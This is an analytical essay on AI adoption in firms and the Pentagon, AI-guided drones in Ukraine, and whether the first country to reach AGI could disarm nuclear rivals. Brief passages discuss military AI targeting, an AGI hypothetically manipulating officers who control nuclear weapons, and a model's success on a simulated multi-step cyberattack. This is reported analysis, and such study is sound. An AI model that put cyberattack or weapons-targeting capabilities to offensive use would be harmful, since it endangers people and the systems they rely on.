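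Larger firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. He also found that a change in the survey question makes results harder to compare over time. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. The share for large firms rose from about 12 percent under the old question in September 2025 to about 30 percent under the new one in February 2026, and much of that increase could come from the wording. On 19 October 2026 the bureau replaced "AI" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order, which may make the next results hard to compare too.

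Other surveys give very different numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys from mid-2024 in which estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

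Shallow use of AI seems common. Tran reports that in a February Census survey, about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any specified task. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that in Goldman Sachs's August survey of alumni of its small-business program, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those alumni had signed up for business training, so they are probably keener than most owners.

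Some evidence suggests that adoption can be fast. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* says that people are taking up generative AI, which produces text, images or code, as rapidly as they took up personal computers in the 1980s. Ding could accept this comparison, since American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. Coding is a stronger counterexample to slow adoption. In December 2025 the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that Claude had written all of his updates to it that month. He was working on his own product, and programmers need few people's permission to adopt such tools. Even so, the change was rapid, since two years earlier AI could reliably complete only very short programming tasks.

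### AI inside the Pentagon

Chatbots have spread faster in the Pentagon than among American firms. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. The site grew from 80,000 users at its launch to 1.5 million by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Constantin calls these daily users, but other reports don't. The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 1 September, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok to the site, which began with Google's Gemini. Later that month a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used the site in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more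 than 2 million users in one week*), which would be about two-thirds of everyone with access.

This is very fast for the Pentagon, and adoption-capacity theory explains it well. Companies had already paid to develop the models, and using a chatbot to draft memos doesn't require an air force to change its purpose. The user count also doesn't distinguish a planner who uses the site all day from a clerk who tried it once that week.

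The use of AI closer to combat is harder to measure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit, says the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February, including target recognition and agents, but a prototype counts the same as Maven in that total. In McGuire, Duffy and colleagues' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of forecasts for the year, Horowitz wrote that the Pentagon's adoption of AI had "a lot more flash than bang". He thought the department was still mostly experimenting, even with proven forms of AI, and wanted it to spend more on uses near the battlefield.

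The 2026 operations in Venezuela and Iran are the best evidence against him. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the US military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that US Central Command had used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Anthropic declined to say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation. If the reports are right, the military used a commercial language model in a major raid little more than a year after the model first became available on classified networks in late 2024.

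That adoption was far quicker than one would expect from the history of electricity. But it isn't clear from the reports what Claude contributed, and the United States had captured a foreign leader and bombed heavily defended countries long before it had language models. An intelligence staff can also add a chatbot without reorganizing, so the episodes are weak evidence of how quickly a force would rebuild itself around AI. The false report about a Chinese ship came from the same war with Iran, so AI had spread faster than the habits needed to check its output.

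### What slows the Pentagon down

Much of the Pentagon's data sits in separate commands and old formats, and nobody has labeled it for AI. Secret data stays on separate networks. A model on an unclassified network can't access it, so engineers have to move each new version of the model onto the classified network. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept the security risk in writing. This approval, called an authority to operate, often takes months, and approval for one network may not cover another. Budgeting adds further delay because the Pentagon starts planning its spending about two years before the money arrives.

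The department also has trouble learning from its purchases. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that an earlier GAO review listed the Pentagon among agencies whose internal policies bar them from collecting lessons from AI acquisitions. GAO has also asked the Pentagon to assign someone to identify, by a set deadline, which employees make up its AI workforce. That recommendation remains open.

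In January the Pentagon issued an order to become an "AI-first" fighting force, KJZZ reports, and in September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The office that helps units use AI responsibly has not kept up. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had at the time. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the office's vacancies during a reorganization.

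GAO argues that this slows adoption, because units take up AI faster when they know how to judge its risks. But having fewer reviewers could also mean fewer delays. GAO's evidence is mostly what officials said would help them, which isn't enough to resolve the question, though it suggests that units want more guidance than they get.

### Could AI speed its own adoption?

The best reply to Horowitz and Ding is that a capable AI system, unlike every earlier general-purpose technology, could do much of the work of putting itself to use. An electric motor could not help anyone redesign the factory. Connecting a model to an old logistics database, however, is mostly programming, which is what current models do best. Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in "Situational Awareness". He expected AI to work like a remote colleague, using the same computer and tools as everyone else, so that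 employers would not have to rebuild their systems around it. Adoption could then look slow for years and speed up suddenly once the systems were good enough.

Mallaby rejects this reasoning as part of what he calls the "singularity delusion". He expects people to insist on supervision and safety checks, and he expects institutions to fight internally over how to adopt AI. A company may need its customers' consent before it feeds their data to a model, and it will want to know who is liable if something goes wrong. Countries also need data centers and electricity to run the models at scale.

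They are partly talking about different work. AI could greatly reduce the labor involved in overcoming each of the Pentagon's obstacles and still leave a decision that someone has to make.

| Obstacle | Work AI could do | What would still need people |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered data | Find, clean and label records | A command's agreement to share them |
| Old systems | Write the connecting code | Access to code that a contractor owns |
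| Authority to operate | Test the software and draft the documents | An official willing to accept the risk |
| Budgets and contracts | Draft requests and compare bids | Votes in Congress and a signed contract |
| Careers and status | Very little | New promotion rules and senior officers' support |

How much time AI saves on approvals depends on why they are slow now. AI could cut a six-month approval to days if the delay comes from a few overworked engineers having to test the software, but better AI might save very little time if the delay comes from officials not wanting to be blamed for a breach. Researchers could test the two views by recording how long approvals take as models improve, and how much of that time is spent on work rather than waiting.

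The strength of Mallaby's obstacles also depends on how much danger people think they are in. Liability and consent matter a great deal to a bank in peacetime, but a government that feared defeat could suspend many of the rules and accept more accidents. Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones shows how quickly an army can change in wartime. An authoritarian rival might feel less bound by such rules even in peacetime. But no government can suspend its need for chips and electricity, and new data centers and power plants take years to build.

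## What does the drone war in Ukraine show?

Small drones have become the main weapon on the front line in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Soldiers use them to watch the enemy, drop grenades, and crash explosives into targets, with a pilot steering by the drone's camera. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn (2026), in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, attribute 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the kill zone to drones. The kill zone is the strip along the front where drones are so numerous that anyone who moves is in danger. In May 2026 it reached 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line, according to *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group.

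The casualty share is an estimate, and outsiders can't easily check it. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces have advanced in two areas of Donetsk Oblast* (2026) describes leaked data from Russia's statistics agency that list 194,885 soldiers as killed in combat, 177,009 of them by explosions or shrapnel. But drones and artillery shells both kill that way, so these figures don't give the share killed by drones.

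### Drones by the million

Russia Matters' *Has the Russian-Ukraine War Reached a Turning Point Favoring Ukraine?* (2026) estimates how many drones each army received from its own factories and from abroad:

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 160,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2025 (forecast or planned) | 6 million | At least 1.5 million |

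These totals are rough, and Ukraine seems to have missed its plan for 2025. It planned to build five million drones and import another million, but Horowitz and his coauthors estimate that it built about four million. They expected it to build five to six million in 2026. Russia has also greatly increased its use of drones. Ukraine's General Staff counted 8,836 Russian attack drones on 2 December 2026, according to UA.News' *The General Staff has released a map of combat operations in Ukraine* (2026). At that rate, Russia would use more than three million in a year, but this is one side's count for a single day.

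Horowitz and his coauthors call such weapons "precise mass". Armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but cheap electronics now let them have many accurate ones. The American-supplied Hornet drone, for example, costs less than $10,000 to make and can fly 150 kilometers. Ukraine uses it to hit trucks on highways far behind the front.

If precise mass wins battles, the country with the best AI could still lose to one with more factories. The United States has the strongest AI companies, but by mid-2026 the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 cheap drones it had ordered under a new program. Ukraine's deputy defense minister said in June that his country could build 20 million drones a year if its allies paid. He was asking for money, so his figure may be optimistic, but Horowitz and his coauthors also report that much of Ukraine's production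 capacity is idle for lack of funds.

### How long does an advantage last?

Most drones depend on a radio link to their pilot, and both armies jam these links. Some drones avoid jamming by using a fiber-optic cable, which unrolls behind them, to carry video and commands. The cable limits their range and can snag. Soldiers hang nets over supply roads to catch drones before they reach a truck. Ukraine resupplies its troops at night, in bad weather or under trees.

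Ukraine also uses drones to shoot down drones. Applebaum (2026), in *Ukraine Is Not Losing. Russia Is Not Winning*, describes visiting one of hundreds of interceptor crews, in a van outside Kyiv with screens that showed countryside more than 100 miles away. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, thinks such defenses are improving quickly, and so doubts that aerial drones will dominate in the long term.

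Horowitz and his coauthors quote a description of how a new Ukrainian product can move from prototype to the front within weeks. Defeating an enemy's whole way of using a weapon takes longer. In early 2025, a Russian drone unit called Rubikon began hunting Ukrainian supply vehicles well behind the front, which helped Russia take the city of Pokrovsk. By August, Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill Rubikon's operators, and by early 2026, about a year after the hunting began, the unit was much less effective. Rubikon may have caused part of this decline itself, because ISW thinks it expanded too quickly to maintain the quality of its recruits and training.

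American HIMARS rockets had a similar history. Ukraine received them in June 2022, and by August 2023 Russian jamming of their satellite guidance had made them much less accurate. Two cases are too few to show how long a cycle typically lasts, but they suggest that a good idea can keep much of its value for several months even against an enemy trying hard to counter it.

Some advantages end for reasons outside either army's control. Early in 2026, SpaceX helped Ukraine's attacks by blocking Russian forces from using its Starlink satellite internet. In November, outages in Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, caused Ukraine to lose more drones, cancel some strikes and have more trouble intercepting Russian drones, according to an ISW report summarized in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ані російські, ані українські сили не просунулися на фронті 28 листопада* (2026).

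### What AI does on the battlefield

AI does four main jobs in the drone war:

- **Target recognition.** Software finds vehicles and other targets in a drone's video, including some that camouflage would hide from a person.
- **Navigation under jamming.** Software helps a drone find its way when it has lost its satellite signal.
- **Guidance in the last stretch of flight.** Software keeps a drone on course if jamming cuts the link to its pilot. With Ukraine's TFL-1 system, a person chooses the target and the drone can then finish the attack alone.
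- **Battle management.** Software combines reports from drones and other sensors and helps commanders decide what to strike. Ukraine made its Delta system, which puts this information on one shared map, mandatory for all units in August 2025. Delta's value comes at least as much from sharing data as from AI.

The best-known measurement comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of attacks that succeed from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven manually flown drones for each success but only one or two autonomous ones. Adding autonomous navigation would therefore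 increase successful attacks as much as building five times as many drones, so better software can partly make up for fewer factories.

The gain may be smaller in practice. Bondar cautions that these strikes aren't very precise, and a drone that lands near a truck may do much less damage than one that hits its engine. She describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, less than the midpoints of her ranges imply.

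Bondar also found that target recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and up to 2 kilometers in ideal conditions, up from 300 meters. Developers must keep retraining the software because the enemy keeps changing its disguises. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine built these tools by retraining publicly available AI models on its own combat data. The data was therefore probably harder for others to copy than the models.

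None of this requires anything close to AGI. In an April 2026 Euromaidan Press article, *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls the current technology "task-level autonomy". The technology can track a target or steer toward one, but it doesn't run the battle.

### Stephen Biddle's comparison with the world wars

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that the weapons in Ukraine are often new but the results mostly aren't. He measured those results in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), a short version of his *Foreign Affairs* essay.

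His first measure is tank losses. In the war's first year and a half, Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone, which was possible because its factories kept building more. At the Battle of Amiens in 1918, Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days, but few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

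Biddle also compares the lethality of artillery across wars. Using Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties, and assuming that artillery caused 85 percent of them, he calculates about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He sees this as a slow, steady increase rather than a revolution, though the rate is nearly three times that of the Second World War. If Ukraine overestimated Russian casualties, the true rate is lower and his case is stronger.

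Biddle makes a similar argument about territory. The first year and a half of the war in Ukraine had long stalemates and sudden advances, as did both world wars. He attributes the similarity to the way armies adapt under fire, by spreading out, taking cover and hiding. According to a summary by SIWPS, Columbia's institute of war and peace studies, Biddle's view is that how armies use technology often matters more than changes in the technology itself.

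His figures are more than three years old. In 2023, artillery caused most casualties, and its crews used drones mainly to find targets. Artillery is no longer the main weapon, so casualties per shell don't show how effective the main weapon is now.

Low tank losses have also become harder to interpret, because an army loses few tanks if it keeps them away from the front. By early January 2026, volunteers at the Oryx project, who count destroyed vehicles from photographs and videos, had confirmed the loss of 13,827 Russian tanks and other armored vehicles, or about 300 a month since the invasion. Over the next five months they confirmed 217 more, or about 43 a month. They update the count irregularly, so the true drop may be smaller, but Russian armor had clearly not become safer. Drones destroyed larger attacks, so Russia had mostly switched to sending groups of one to three soldiers forward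 on foot.

Adaptation like this greatly limits what an army can do. An army that can't gather tanks or infantry within 30 kilometers of the front has lost one of its main ways of winning, even if few of its tanks are destroyed. Biddle's measures don't capture this limitation.

They can also miss large effects that cancel out. If drones help both armies about equally, the front will move slowly, as in 1917. The same would happen if drones made no difference. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how the war would have gone if only one side had drones.

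The fighting in the Black Sea comes closest to such a test. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its drone boats and missiles forced much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol in Crimea. The fleet adapted by moving to Novorossiysk, farther east, and Ukraine later attacked it there too. Russia still has far more warships and fires cruise missiles from them, so Ukraine doesn't control the sea. But Ukraine achieved more than it could have with the navy it had in 2022, and more than Biddle's account would lead one to expect.

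Other analysts disagree about whether to call the change a revolution. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, supported Biddle's view that it was not, partly because people still flew most of the drones and few were connected in wide networks. Delta and autonomous guidance have since weakened both reasons. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Zagorodnyuk argues that the war has now changed military doctrine enough to count as a revolution.

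### Did drones reverse Russia's momentum?

In June 2026, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn argued that Ukraine's drone innovation had reversed a year of Russian gains. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February, and its drones were hitting supply routes, radars and jamming equipment 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front. They thought Ukraine was fielding precise mass faster than Russia could counter it. But they called the Ukrainian gains small and said Ukraine's progress might not make a peace settlement more likely.

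Other sources agree that Russia's advance had slowed but disagree on whether it was losing ground. ISW found that Russia lost a net 116 square kilometers in April, while DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping group, recorded Russian gains every month. By DeepState's count, Russia gained 734 square kilometers from January to 20 June 2026, down from 2,164 over an equally long period at the end of 2025.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown was due to drones. In April the military analyst Michael Kofman, just back from the front, said Ukraine was doing better than expected *despite* losing its edge in drones, according to Hvylya's *15 Soldiers per Kilometer*. The same month, Ma (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *New drones are giving Ukraine a battlefield advantage*. ISW wrote in May that Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage, but it also credited Ukraine's success to better planning,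 a new command structure and months of attacks on Russian air defenses before ground troops moved. That supports Biddle, because Ukraine did best when it combined its drones with better methods.

The rest of 2026 mostly confirmed the June assessment. Russia has gained an average of 10.5 square kilometers a month since May, according to an AFP analysis of ISW's data in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. ISW had put Russia's advance in 2025 at 13.2 square kilometers a day. ISW has since changed its method to discount some Russian claims, which somewhat exaggerates the difference, but the slowdown is still very large.

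Russia lost a net 27 square kilometers in October. ISW judged that Russia had lost the initiative across most of the front, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). In November, Russia gained a net 20 square kilometers. Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month, the most since the invasion began, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). That is about 3,400 casualties per square kilometer of net gain, or about 350 per square kilometer seized if the territory Russia lost elsewhere is not subtracted. Both ratios rely on Ukraine's count of its enemy's casualties.

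Ukraine has done more to stop Russia's advance than to drive Russia back. Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre* (2026) reports President Zelensky's claim that his forces have retaken 875 square kilometers in one southeastern area since January. Russia still holds about 19 percent of the country, and it has responded by firing more ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities. Cheap drones don't stop those missiles, and Ukraine is short of the American Patriot interceptors that can.

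Technology therefore seems to matter more than Biddle allowed in 2023, but not enough to refute him. Drones changed who can move, where, and with what losses, and they probably helped a smaller army stop a larger one. But after almost five years neither side has used them to achieve a breakthrough, and Biddle's explanation that both sides adapt still fits that well. Horowitz can accept that drones had these effects and still object to building policy around a race to AGI.

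### From Ukraine to AGI

Weisiger writes that every innovation in the Ukraine war has drawn a countermeasure, and that the most useful weapons become the enemy's first targets. He argues that an army run by AGI would also lose its best machines quickly and could fight only as fast as it replaced them.

The war is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive. TFL-1 would work the same way if nobody ever built AGI, and a stalled front wouldn't delay AGI. The war is better evidence about AI's military impact, but only in one particular situation. Both armies had drones from the start, bought parts from China and copied each other's ideas. AI mostly helped them detect targets and steer drones, while people chose what to attack and planned the campaigns.

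The comparison with AGI is weakest on planning. Ukraine's improved planning in 2026 came from human staff officers. If Biddle is right that methods decide battles more than equipment does, an AGI that planned much better than those officers could matter more than any drone, because it would invent better methods.

Speed could also change the cycle of countermeasures. Suppose an army fields a new device every twelve weeks and its enemy needs eight weeks to counter each one. Two-thirds of the time, the army then has a device that the enemy can't stop. If AI let the army field one every four weeks and the enemy still needed eight weeks to counter each, the army would always have two such devices. If the enemy also became three times faster, the army would again have one only two-thirds of the time.

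Ukraine resembles the last case, because neither army stayed far ahead for long. But a design is useful only after factories have built thousands of copies and soldiers have learned to use them. The need to replace machines, which Weisiger points out, would therefore still limit an army whose AI invented something new every day.

Weisiger accepts that a wide gap in capability can be devastating. He cites the Iraq War as proof that an army unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. Whether AGI would create a gap that wide between great powers depends on how far ahead its first owner was and how quickly others caught up. The war in Ukraine can't show this because the two armies stayed close in capability.

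## Would the first country with AGI gain a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals, who could not catch up. The usual argument that AGI would give its first owner one has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers, so each model helps to build a better one.
2. The country that gets there first pulls away, because its progress speeds up before anyone else's does.
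3. It turns its lead into weapons or cyber tools that can disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces.
4. It uses those tools, or threatens to, and its rivals have to do what it wants.

A skeptic needs to refute only one of these. Dario Amodei made a cautious version of the argument in January 2025, when he wrote that a temporary American lead might become durable because AI can help build smarter AI. In "AI 2027", a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Lindsay quotes, officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

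Mitre's "wonder weapon", an idea from a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, belongs to the third step, but he claims less for it than the name suggests. The first strike he described to senators would stop the enemy from retaliating by cyberattack, but the enemy would still have its missiles. He thought such a weapon could upset the military balance in key regions, which is far less than ruling the world. He also told the senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. The description of a Harvard event on the paper, where Mitre was one of the speakers, calls AGI plausible but its pace "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty".

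### How long would a lead last?

Suppose two countries' AI improves along the same path, with one country a few months behind the other. If capability (for example, the amount of useful research a country's AI does in a day) doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months, the leader's AI is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's edge with a 3-month lead | Leader's edge with an 8-month lead |
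|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 256 times |

Self-improving AI matters so much to those who expect a decisive advantage because, when progress is fast enough, a rival can stay the same number of months behind and still end up hopelessly outmatched. But once progress slows again, the rival reaches the same point a few months later. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless it uses that time to stop the rival.

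In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that a country could secure a lasting victory only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They also doubt that AI self-improvement would be explosive. So far, developers have had to multiply their computing power for each equal gain in performance, and Arbel and Tokson expect chips and electricity to run short before ideas do.

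Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States vary widely. Mallaby said in June 2026 that China was eight months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from an earlier 12–14 months. The gap between released models may also differ from the gap between unreleased ones. Still, most of these estimates are close to or below the six-month gap in "AI 2027", so whether the leader gained a decisive advantage would depend heavily on the speed of any takeoff.

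Rivals follow closely because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Companies also train models on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this, generating more than 16 million exchanges.

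There are some good reasons to expect a longer lead. Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. If AI did the research, that ratio would largely determine how many artificial researchers each country could run, and a country that stole a model would still need chips to run it. Rivals also couldn't copy the answers of a model that a company kept to itself. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. They treat these technologies as different from AI, but the best AI runs on chips made with those chipmaking machines.

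ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the US-China AI contest, and notes that an earlier version of the forecast had transformative AI arriving in 2026 or 2027 rather than 2028. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it leaves open what would happen if the technology did arrive.

### What intelligence can't do in a war

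Weisiger's point about unpredictable enemies comes from game theory. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two roads and the defender has enough troops to block only one, even a perfect defender guesses wrong half the time. Randomness therefore gives an attacker limited protection against a cleverer enemy. The defender may still see the attackers once they set off, and a defender with more troops can block both roads.

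Weisiger adds that great victories over strong opponents have usually been gambles. In 1940 Germany deceived France about where its main attack would come and sent its army through the Ardennes. If the French and British had understood sooner, they could have cut that army off. He argues that an AGI might identify the best gamble, but it would still be a gamble. He also expects a newly deployed military AGI, like current AI, to have blind spots that an enemy could find.

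Lindsay holds that people have to supply the judgment about goals and values. This is a good reason to doubt that an army could run itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI would give the country that owns it a decisive advantage, because a president could set the goal of disarming an enemy and leave AI to work out how. The president would still have to judge whether an untested plan was worth the risk of losing several cities.

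Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum, his coauthor on a *Foreign Affairs* article, dispute the link between having a model and having power. Mallaby accepts that AI is progressing quickly, calling it "an extraordinary ride" in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. But he told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that having the best model on a server inside a laboratory "isn't the whole enchilada", because he expects institutions to adopt it slowly. The writer Dan Wang similarly says, in a passage that the Lowy Institute reproduces, that he is a skeptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage", not of AI, and he wants the United States to build more power plants and revive its factories.

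The fourth step also requires the losing country to obey, and Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from installing communist governments in Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The comparison is inexact because the United States had few bombs and no quick way to deliver them. But it had something closer to a decisive weapon than any country has had since, and the Soviet Union still developed its own bomb.

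The fourth step is more plausible if the winner has limited aims. American forces, for instance, toppled the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks. A country that only wanted to destroy a rival's data centers would not need to govern that rival afterward.

### Five answers from one collection

RAND and Perry World House asked specialists what a race to AGI would do to international security, and published their papers as Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Mitre and Horowitz were among the editors. The five papers give quite different answers:

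| Author | When AGI arrives | What being first would bring | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | AGI could calm crises by helping governments foresee consequences | A long, murky period beforehand in which states misjudge each other |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | A lead, with other states not far behind | Accidents, misuse and war as competitors cut corners |
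| James Fearon | The argument doesn't depend on it | Little extra power over a nuclear-armed state | Terrorists with biological weapons, and mass propaganda |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Less important than what leaders believe it would bring | Attacks meant to slow a rival's AI |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Probably too short a lead to reshape the world order | Military AI that inspectors can't tell from civilian AI |

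Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects AGI much sooner than the others but doesn't expect a lasting winner. He thinks companies' security is too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing their models, so a shortage of computing power would be rivals' main constraint. Vaynman and Volpe add that a leading country would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, which would make it more cautious about using that lead.

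Kreps and Fearon disagree about what AGI could predict. Kreps hopes that it would simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and that rivals who saw similar forecasts would misread each other less. Fearon thinks that no intelligence could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the outcome depends on too many details that nobody can observe. Great-power wars are also so rare that there is almost no data for checking a forecast. If he is right, AGI would be less useful both for calming a crisis and for planning a surprise attack.

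### What would it take to disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to the third step. Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, stresses that they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country that cares more about the outcome can outbid one with a much better army.

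To escape this, an AGI would have to do some combination of the following:

- **Find and destroy the weapons.** It would have to locate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and the attacker would have to hit nearly all of them at about the same time.
- **Cut off the command system.** If no launch order got through, surviving weapons would be useless for a while. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
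- **Intercept whatever survived.** Defenses would have to be almost perfect, and they would have to stop bombs that arrived by boat or truck as well as by missile.

Hidden launchers make it hard for an attacker to rule out retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent, the figure rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city to a surviving launcher. The attacker would also have to trust its own estimate of these chances, because it could not rehearse the attack against the real enemy.

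Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Geist argues that combining reports from many sensors into one accurate picture can become too hard for any computer, and that a country can make it even harder by adding decoys. This is a strong argument that a country can't be certain its picture is accurate, but a weaker argument that it can't get a good approximation, because computers often find useful answers to problems they can't solve exactly.

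Fearon expects the target to adapt too. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal, an idea he credits to a colleague. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses can't stop. A desperate country might smuggle bombs into its rival's territory in advance. These measures would all be dangerous, and Fearon worries about the arms race that could follow.

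He admits that someone who credits AGI with any power that physics allows can always describe a way around a defense, and that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash the officers who control the weapons. He calls this way of arguing "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

Experts who start from the same facts disagree partly because they compare AGI with different nuclear forces. Fearon considers a force that has had time to respond, though he accepts that AGI might well improve the odds of a successful first strike against today's forces. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, while a new class of submarines takes more than a decade to design and build. Decoys and dispersal are faster, so the result may depend on how much a country could do with what it already had.

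They also differ on how much certainty an attacker would want. Fearon and Weisiger assume that leaders won't risk their cities on an untried plan. That is reasonable, but it depends on the leaders being sane and not desperate. Mueller adds that a false belief that a disarming strike is possible could frighten a rival into attacking first.

A Lowy Institute article takes the opposite view from Fearon's. It argues that mutual destruction no longer deters anyone, and that states will race toward AGI even at a high risk of catastrophe because the loser forfeits its sovereignty. This assumes that the winner would gain supremacy. A state whose submarines survived would keep its sovereignty even if it lost, so it would have much less reason to race.

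### Are cyberattacks the exception?

Most of these objections are weaker in cyberspace. A cyber tool needs no factory, copies of it cost almost nothing, and a model on a company's server could start using it within minutes. Weisiger thinks AGI is more likely to far outperform people in cyberspace than in any other domain, but still doubts that it could leave an enemy defenseless, because militaries keep critical systems on isolated networks.

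In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model had finished a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But finishing at all is impressive, because errors accumulate over long tasks. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30 percent chance of finishing would have to succeed at each step about 96 percent of the time.

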